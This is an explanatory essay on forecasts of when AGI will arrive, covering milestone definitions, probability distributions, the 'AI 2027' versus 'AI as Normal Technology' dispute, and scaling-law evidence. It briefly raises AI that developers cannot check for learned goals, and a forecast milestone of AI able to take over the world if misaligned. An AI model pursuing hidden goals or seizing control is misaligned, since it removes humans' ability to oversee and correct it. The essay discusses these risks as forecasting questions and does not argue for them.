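# The linked beliefs behind forecasts of when AGI will arrive

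## What a forecast of AGI depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one. Forecasts of when someone will succeed range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and some forecasters allow that it may never happen. People who expect AGI soon also tend to disagree with people who expect it late about how far the present methods of building AI can go, what intelligence consists of, which abilities machines still lack, and how quickly a new technology changes an economy.

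AI systems in late 2026 are already strong. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that in November the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. AI also speeds up the research that produces its successors, though forecasters dispute how much.

### How the definition moves the date

OpenAI describes AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). This description doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", whether physical labour is included, or how much the system may cost to run. Forecasters therefore choose milestones that are easier to recognise, and that choice alone can shift the forecast date by decades.

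Some forecasts concern only programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. All three work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the group's August figures, Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

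A much wider milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a milestone of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each of these occupations. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming the milestone is reached before 2100.

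Other surveys include physical work. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which covers plumbing and surgery as well as programming. The median answer was 2060 in their 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. Both figures are out of date because they came before most of the progress that forecasters now argue about.

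Forecasts from different groups can differ because of the definition used or because of who answered. LEAP makes the effect of the definition easier to isolate, because the same panel dated two milestones in the same weeks of April and May 2026. The first was an AI succeeding 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) said 2028. The second was AGI, defined to cover all desk work, which the same two groups put roughly twenty years later, at 2050 and 2047.

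Forecasters can disagree, however, about how far apart two milestones are. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. They think the gap could be very short because automated researchers would soon build whatever was still missing. Someone who doubts that automated researchers could do this so quickly can accept the 2027 date and still expect the automation of other professions to take much longer.

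Wording does not account for the whole spread either. The AI Futures Project's broadest milestone before superintelligence, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This requires more ability than LEAP's 90th percentile, yet the group expects it much earlier than the LEAP experts expect their milestone. Two other differences explain a little of this gap, but most of it must come from elsewhere. LEAP's milestone has conditions on price and commercial availability, and the AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

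By some definitions, AGI has already arrived. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the leading AI systems of the time should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but grants that the point is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from a distance but hard for hikers to locate as they walk into it.

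### Timelines as probability distributions

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another stated milestone will arrive. A useful timeline gives a probability for each date, because a single year can mislead badly. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project and one of the best-known people to expect AGI soon. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution has a long tail on only one side because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive almost arbitrarily late. Sorted by American presidential terms, the same distribution put 28% on the current term, 35% on the next,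 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later.

Readers have misread a forecast before by confusing the most likely year with the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, and many readers took the title for a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

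The LEAP figures need similar care. Panelists gave two numbers, a probability that AGI comes before 2100 and a date on the assumption that it does. Combining them takes one line of arithmetic:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, given that it comes before 2100)

The median expert gave 80% for the first factor. For the second, the experts' medians were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The products are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The even-odds date for AGI among these experts therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline year. (The result is approximate, because medians taken across many people do not multiply exactly.)

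Some apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Ord points out that "we could see the world transformed in a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty" are compatible. Both are true on his own forecast, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. But experts' distributions also differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts, across all its questions, to the uncertainty each expert expressed and the rest to differences between experts.

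### Cruxes, and four questions under most forecasts

Forecasters call a question a crux for someone if learning the answer would change that person's forecast. Suppose a person gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, but would go up to 70% on learning that AI will soon be able to run a research laboratory unaided, and down to 20% on learning that it won't. Whether AI will soon be able to do this is a crux for that person. It is not a crux for a second person who would stay near 20% either way, so the two could agree on the answer without their AGI forecasts getting any closer.

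Most forecasters answer four broad questions, explicitly or implicitly. The first is whether AI will keep improving through scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The increase from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4 was about as large. Anyone who expects another such increase to improve AI as much as the last one did has a reason to expect AGI around 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, the same reasoning implies that the chance of it arriving falls with each later year, because the largest computing clusters would already cost about as much as the American economy could bear.

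A forecaster also needs a view of what intelligence is. If high scores on tests of mathematics and science reflect a general ability, machines that achieve them are close to AGI. But the tests may instead measure the skills that are easiest to mark, in which case the scores are much weaker evidence about jobs with conflicting feedback and no single right answer. So a person can expect test scores to climb quickly and still expect AGI to arrive late, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes.

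A forecast also depends on which abilities machines still lack and how hard those are to supply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points to learning on the job, and once gave a median of 2032 for AI that does this as easily as a person in any white-collar role. Others point to dexterity. The computer scientist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is far easier to make a computer play a board game at expert level than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, and the same may hold for other things people find effortless. Hastings-Woodhouse presents the counterargument that AI research may be the only job machines need to master, since automated researchers could close the remaining gaps. Whether they could do so with a fixed stock of chips and data is an open question.

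Finally, a forecast depends on how quickly AI capability changes the economy, though how much this matters varies with the milestone. An Automated Coder has to satisfy only one company. LEAP's AGI has to be a product with a tolerable price. Ord prefers to forecast AI with dramatic effects on the world, and one of his examples is AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. That could not happen until many employers had changed how they work.

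### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Several forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic had given it unusual access. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They report that METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

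Their dates moved accordingly. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November every author expected one in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but still put the chance for 2027 at somewhat under one half.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
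|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same assumption |
| Toby Ord, in Forethought | 2026 | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
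| Ege Erdil, a researcher cited in Forethought | About 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | All non-physical work, with a cost limit | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | All non-physical work, with a cost limit | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

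The LEAP survey closed six months before METR's assessment appeared, and its panelists might answer differently now. There were already signs that they underestimated short-term progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% success. One Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This favours the earlier dates, but how strongly depends on whether near-term results are good evidence about AGI, which is disputed.

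### The same evidence, different dates

Forecasters have to some extent moved together, but a year of striking results and constant public argument has not brought them into agreement. Ord notes that over five years the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5, and that people with "long" timelines now often mean ten or twenty years. He also found that between 2023 and early 2026 Kokotajlo's distribution shifted later and Erdil's shifted earlier. Kokotajlo's then moved sharply earlier again in November.

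Forecasters can accept METR's assessment and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he came to think they were weak support for any such date. He wrote that the findings concern the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches experts in every field. He considers that step the real crux, and METR had offered no evidence about it.

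Others drew sceptical conclusions from data released by the AI companies. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan saw no sign of an approaching intelligence explosion in Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI now performs. He argued that handing tasks to AI falls far short of automating a whole process, and even further short of speeding up progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long.

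Part of the trouble is that the most important evidence is limited. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. But forecasters were also slow to change their forecasts before November. In the spring, LEAP repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, and nearly as many of the rest moved down as up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared their position with that of *AI 2027* and concluded that a middle ground is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview struggle even to understand the other.

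## What makes a set of beliefs a worldview

Narayanan and Kapoor define a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods of inquiry, predictions and possibly values. They write that these parts reinforce each other and form a "tight bundle". For example, someone who assumes that AI will soon speed up its own development has a reason to forecast with year-by-year scenarios, since each year could be very different from the last. Such scenarios need names for stages of AI ability. Once forecasters have those names, they can easily read a new test result as progress towards the next stage, which makes the original assumption look better supported.

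A bundle is a set of beliefs that people usually hold or reject together. A worldview is a bundle whose beliefs also support one another, so a person who gave up one would have less reason to hold the others. People can hold beliefs together without this support, for example because they picked them up from the same friends.

### Two documents from April 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their worldview in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute about two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that AI is unimportant. Commentators soon treated the two documents as representing opposite camps. *Understanding AI as a social technology* cites the journalist Ezra Klein as one who did so.

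| Question | *AI as Normal Technology* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| What mainly drives change? | People and organisations adopting AI | AI automating the research that improves AI |
| How soon will the effects be very large? | Over decades | Within a decade, exceeding the Industrial Revolution |
| Can AI far surpass people? | In few real-world tasks; "superintelligence" is incoherent as usually conceived | Yes, at every task, during 2027 in the scenario |
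| Can people stay in control? | Yes, without technical breakthroughs | Uncertain, because developers cannot check what goals a model has learned |
| How should one study the future? | Learn from past technologies; describe a median outcome without probabilities | Extrapolate trends, run war games, write a detailed scenario with numbers |
| What should governments do? | Build resilience to surprises and avoid drastic interventions | No recommendation; the authors aimed at accurate prediction |

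Kokotajlo and colleagues were less sure of the pace than the table suggests. They thought the progression from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses all humans could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

The answers within each column fit together. If AI takes over AI research, the abilities of the leading company's newest model matter more than anything else, so a forecaster should track them closely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. They divide the path to social impact into four stages: developers build models, companies turn the models into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and many of these limits lie outside the AI. Improving the AI's design doesn't remove those limits, so people have time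 to shape the outcome.

*On different worldviews*, a short commentary, attributes the difference more to framing than to concrete predictions. One side places AI at the centre of events, and the other treats it as one big technology among many. But their predictions also differ, since one side expects within years what the other expects to take decades.

The two groups also disagree about which questions are worth answering. The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and regards the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that scenario forecasting only makes sense within the *AI 2027* worldview, because in their own, human and political choices leave very different futures open.

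### Whether a middle position is possible

Narayanan and Kapoor base their doubts about a middle ground on the following argument:

1. Each document gives a coherent causal account of how AI will affect society.
2. The two accounts are very different.
3. Someone who takes some parts from one account and some from the other therefore risks holding an inconsistent set of beliefs.

They also conclude that if their view is mistaken, it is more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong.

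The two accounts contradict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI could remove the obstacles to its own use by becoming more capable, while *AI 2027* says that a superintelligent AI could, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Whether a mixture of beliefs is inconsistent depends on which beliefs it contains. Suppose someone expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and also expects hospitals to take until 2050 to reorganise around AI. These two beliefs conflict only if the person also believes that such an AI would quickly get around whatever is slowing the hospitals down. Otherwise they are consistent, though either may still be false.

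A forecast can also land in the middle when no worldview does. Imagine a person who gives the *AI 2027* account a 30% chance of being right and the normal-technology account 70%. She thinks AI would transform the economy by 2035 with probability 80% on the first account and 5% on the second. Her overall forecast is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

or about 28%. She hasn't combined parts of the two accounts. She is unsure which of them is true, and nothing in the argument against mixing counts against her.

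People can also easily mistake an unfamiliar combination of beliefs for an inconsistent one. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) gave the example of the Shakers, a religious community who practised celibacy, wore plain dress, held property in common and kept out of politics. They also prized technical progress and built a prototype of the washing machine, which would surprise a visitor who knew the Amish and expected the Shakers to distrust machinery too. Converse observed that people who know a belief system well tend to feel that its parts follow from one another, even where strict logic does not connect them. If he is right, a mixed view of AI may seem incoherent because people are used to the two standard ones.

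Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give reason to doubt that they would be wrong about everything at once. Their economic argument is that better AI will not overcome the barriers to its adoption. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it with their own goals. They write that the two arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one while rejecting the other or remaining undecided about it. They found that the economic argument resonated most with readers, including people who lead AI strategy in various industries.

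Both arguments rest on a few shared premises, notably that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. Evidence against this premise would weaken the whole position, but evidence that hospitals were adopting AI much faster than expected would weaken only the economic argument.

In 2021 Kokotajlo, a forecaster from the other camp, published *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its predictions about the technology as "eerily accurate", but write that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. This is only one case, and the forecast predates *AI 2027*, but it suggests that someone can understand how AI will develop and still misjudge what society will do with it.

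### Two accounts of what the dispute is about

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic". He and his colleagues expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer apply. In his view the strongest reply is therefore the group's entire body of work. He also disputes six particular claims, which he takes to be:

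- advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists;
- AI progress has strict speed limits;
- superintelligence is meaningless or impossible;
- control without alignment is enough for safety;
- policymakers can identify a class of "speculative" risks and give it low priority;
- nobody needs to prepare yet for risks that are not immediate.

Alexander's answer on speculative risks is more about method than about AI. He recalls an article the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in early March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading. Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the growth in cases, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. Alexander thinks people who dismiss speculative AI risks make a mistake like the base-raters'. He admits that alarming extrapolations have also failed, and gives the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a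 possible example. So the analogy supports taking uncertain risks seriously, but we can't use it to decide which extrapolation to trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor decided not to reply to Alexander point by point. They wrote that the cruxes he identified are quite different from their own, and that any reply would probably talk past him in turn. Self-improving AI is the central question for Alexander, and he was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They consider it less important because obstacles outside the AI would remain. Alexander is not sure how much of a crux superintelligence is, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat its incoherence or impossibility as a basic premise.

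They say that whether AI will achieve recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it does. If learning this would make them less confident, then it is to some extent a crux for them too.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard one exchange with Alexander as the best illustration of the difficulty. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. Alexander replied that evolution on the savannah never selected for the best possible forecasting score, so there is no reason to expect human ability to be near the maximum. But Narayanan and Kapoor count the tools people have mastered, including AI, as part of human ability rather than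 defining it biologically, so better AI often raises human performance too. They read his reply several times and still could not tell where they agreed with him.

Part of this disagreement is about vocabulary, and the two sides could resolve that part by stating which tools the human team may use. A forecasting contest could answer the factual question that remains.

Alexander also reads similar evidence differently from Narayanan and Kapoor. To show how fast AI is spreading, he cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The figures measure different things, so both may be correct. Each side chose the measure that matters in its own account.

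Even so, Alexander describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents, because many of their policy proposals match his own. By September 2025, the two groups were drafting a joint statement.

### Correlation across people and dependence within one person

In his study of political opinion, Converse distinguished two kinds of constraint between beliefs. "Static constraint" is how well an observer can predict a person's other beliefs after learning one of them. For example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive income tax. "Dynamic constraint" is the probability that a change in one belief would psychologically require a change in another. A survey might show that people who expect AGI soon also tend to expect rapid economic change. This would be evidence of static constraint, but it would not establish that these people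 would revise the second belief if they gave up the first.

The same distinction applies to forecasts of AI. Take two beliefs, A and B. They are positively correlated across people if

share of people who hold B, among those who hold A > share of people who hold B overall

They depend on each other within one person's beliefs if

P(B given A) ≠ P(B)

where P is that person's own degree of confidence. The first formula counts people, and a single survey can test it. The second concerns what one person would think after learning something new. To test it, a researcher has to ask that person about hypothetical cases or change one belief and see whether the other moves.

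Two beliefs can be correlated even when neither depends on the other. In an invented example, fifty engineers and fifty economists attend a conference. Among the engineers, 80% believe that AGI will arrive by 2035 and 80% believe that machines could be conscious, but an engineer who holds one belief is no more likely than other engineers to hold the other. Among the economists, 20% hold each belief, and the two are again unrelated. Altogether, 50 people expect AGI by 2035, and 34 of them (32 engineers and 2 economists) also believe that machines could be conscious. That is 68%, compared with 50% of everyone at the conference, so the beliefs are correlated. But if the engineers learned that AGI would not arrive until 2060, they would have no reason to change their minds about consciousness.

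People's forecasts can also depend on another belief even when the two are uncorrelated across a group. Suppose that half of a second group believe governments will soon treat AI as a military priority, and the rest do not. Some members think this would bring AGI closer, because governments would pay for more computing power. They put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% if governments make AI a military priority and 40% if they don't. An equal number think it would delay AGI, because governments would restrict research, so they put the chance at 40% if governments do this and 60% if they don't. If these two views are equally common among members who expect military priority and members who don't, the average forecast is 50% in both groups. A survey would then find no correlation, even though every member's forecast would change by 20 percentage points depending on what governments did.

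Political opinions can be correlated even when changing one does not change the others. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments on members of the public and on political elites. They changed people's opinion on one issue and checked whether related opinions changed too. Often they did not, even among people whose opinions had been correlated beforehand. The pooled effect on the other attitudes was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects nine misstatements in the article but does not change this result.

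A possible explanation is that people don't notice that two issues are connected. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports an experiment in which 2,414 Americans received facts about income inequality and social mobility. Some of them were also told that the two issues were linked. The facts had large effects on the beliefs they addressed but didn't affect the surrounding beliefs.

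Even so, the psychologist Mark Brandt, whom Grossmann interviewed in *How we connect our political beliefs*, found that individuals do have coherent belief systems, though the connections in one person's mind need not match the pattern across society. The connections within the person also predicted how opinions change better than the society-wide pattern did.

How far this carries over to AI forecasters is uncertain, because the experiments concerned political attitudes and many forecasters write out their arguments and look for contradictions. An older experiment described by Converse gives some reason to expect a difference. The psychologist William McGuire scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out the connections. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent. If merely encountering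 related ideas close together has this effect, people who think about AI for a living may have more tightly connected beliefs than the average voter. This is a reason to test forecasters directly rather than rely on correlations between their beliefs.

### People who belong to neither camp

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that you can no longer infer most of what a person thinks about AI from when they expect AGI. Even people who worry little about AI causing human extinction now often expect AGI within five or ten years, or think it has already arrived. She suspects that many of them have very short timelines to AGI but think AI will take a very long time to transform the real world.

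To show the difference, she asks readers to suppose that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year. Some people expect AI to become vastly superhuman within months and then to produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. Others think AI must first automate the physical production of chips and everything else it runs on, which would take longer but would still make the world unrecognisable within years. The sceptics she has in mind expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to prevent a slowdown.

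All three groups could therefore agree on the date of AGI and disagree about almost everything that follows. Cotra adds that people with the very shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to use a milder definition of AGI, so some of these mixed positions come partly from wording. She also says that people who expect slower change after full automation of science probably expect that milestone to arrive later. Beliefs about when AGI will arrive and what will follow are therefore correlated, but loosely enough that many people hold one without the other.

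The sceptics' combination of beliefs is also closer to the normal-technology view than to a midpoint between the camps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impacts to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they write that a disappointing new model is no reason to agree with them. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems that could take over most of a chief executive's big decisions. Its author concludes that such systems would think much as humans do and wonders whether "normal" is the right word for them.

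Some people on the other side deny that a middle position is possible. *The future will be weirder than that*, which discusses what transformative AI would mean for farm animals, argues that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows down, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. It rules out any future in which factory farming persists alongside transformative AI. The argument depends heavily on the word "transformative". If an AI counts as transformative only when it changes the world radically, a world with both transformative AI and ordinary farms is ruled out by definition. Cotra's sceptics could accept this and reply that the AGI they expect in five years will not be transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly observe that worldviews, including their own, can contradict each other while each seems almost tautological to the people who hold it.

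Other positions do not lie on a line between the two camps. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, object to writers who treat AGI as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions. Public debate is more varied still, with more than a dozen stances. Some people think AGI is a severe danger but that careful work gives humanity decent odds. Others think it will almost certainly kill everyone. Some want to build it as quickly as possible because they see no great risk, and others want Western countries to build it before China does. Some consider it hugely important but beyond anyone's influence, some see almost no chance of it in the next thirty years, and some call the whole concept meaningless because intelligence is not a single thing. Many others care mainly about discrimination by AI systems.

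These stances differ on at least four questions: when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it is, who should build it, and whether anyone can change the outcome. Someone who wants to stop AGI and someone who wants to speed it up may both expect it in five years.

Such a list refutes the claim that only two positions are possible, but it doesn't show how many people hold each one. For example, four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations of answers. A determined interviewer might find someone who held each combination, even if nine in ten people held one of the two most familiar.

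## The belief that scaling leads to AGI soon

Most forecasters who expect AGI within a few years rely on a chain of four claims, and each link rests on its own assumptions.

1. Prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. This assumes that the pattern holds beyond the largest models trained so far, and that developers can keep getting enough chips and useful data.
2. A model with lower prediction error has broader and more useful skills. This assumes that predicting text well takes abilities that carry over to other work.
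3. The length of task that AI can complete will keep growing at about its recent rate. This assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, and that long tasks don't need some ability that short ones fail to test.
4. AI will then take over AI research, and progress will speed up. This assumes that a shortage of research labour holds progress back more than a shortage of chips for experiments.

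This chain of beliefs developed between 2020 and 2024. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued from GPT-3's success that simple neural networks become more generally intelligent when developers make them much larger and give them enough data. The same year, Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, using "biological anchors" such as the amount of computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Her median estimate for when such an AI would arrive was about 2050. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner added up the expected growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He thought automated researchers could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

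These works are now mainly of historical interest, but Cotra's largest error, which was about algorithmic progress, is still instructive. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200%. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 14, while 200% multiplies it by about 59,000.

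### Computing power and prediction error

Developers begin by pretraining a language model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. They measure its error by the loss. This is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, a result that the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why AI companies buy so many chips. For computing power, the law has the form

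L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

where

- L is the loss;
- C is the computing power used in training;
- E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable;
- C₀ is a constant that researchers fit to the data;
- α sets how quickly the loss falls.

Kaplan and colleagues left out E and found an α of about 0.05. With that α, ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 (roughly a million) times as much computing power. Even if computing power grows tenfold every year, the loss falls by a little less each year.

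OpenAI's models did not follow this pattern in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of his figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the best recent models. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%.

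*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss record. In the fit, which excludes an unreleased OpenAI model, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), sees the record as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating. The pseudonymous commenter gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), has a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used spare computing power.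 gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless there is a better one.

OpenAI's record gives gw some support. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so the sevenfold ratio partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the fast decline could continue, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The size of the break is also somewhat uncertain because of measurement problems. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, its test sample is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

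A more general objection to this link is that developers may run short of good data. Data has mattered more than the formula suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly public datasets and yearly public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes. These results show that a developer can respond to a shortage by improving the data it already has, but the experiments were far smaller than a commercial training run.

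### Prediction error and skill

Pachocki argues that the many techniques developers apply after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would reduce the loss that far in five or six months at the rate METR measured for 2026, or in about three years at the earlier rate. The formula predicts the loss, but nobody has a formula for which abilities appear at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted where on OpenAI's scale any particular ability would appear.

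A model's skill can also improve without a lower loss. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, although their losses were similar. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a pretrained model for successful answers, and from training models to reason at length before they answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, regards loss as an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

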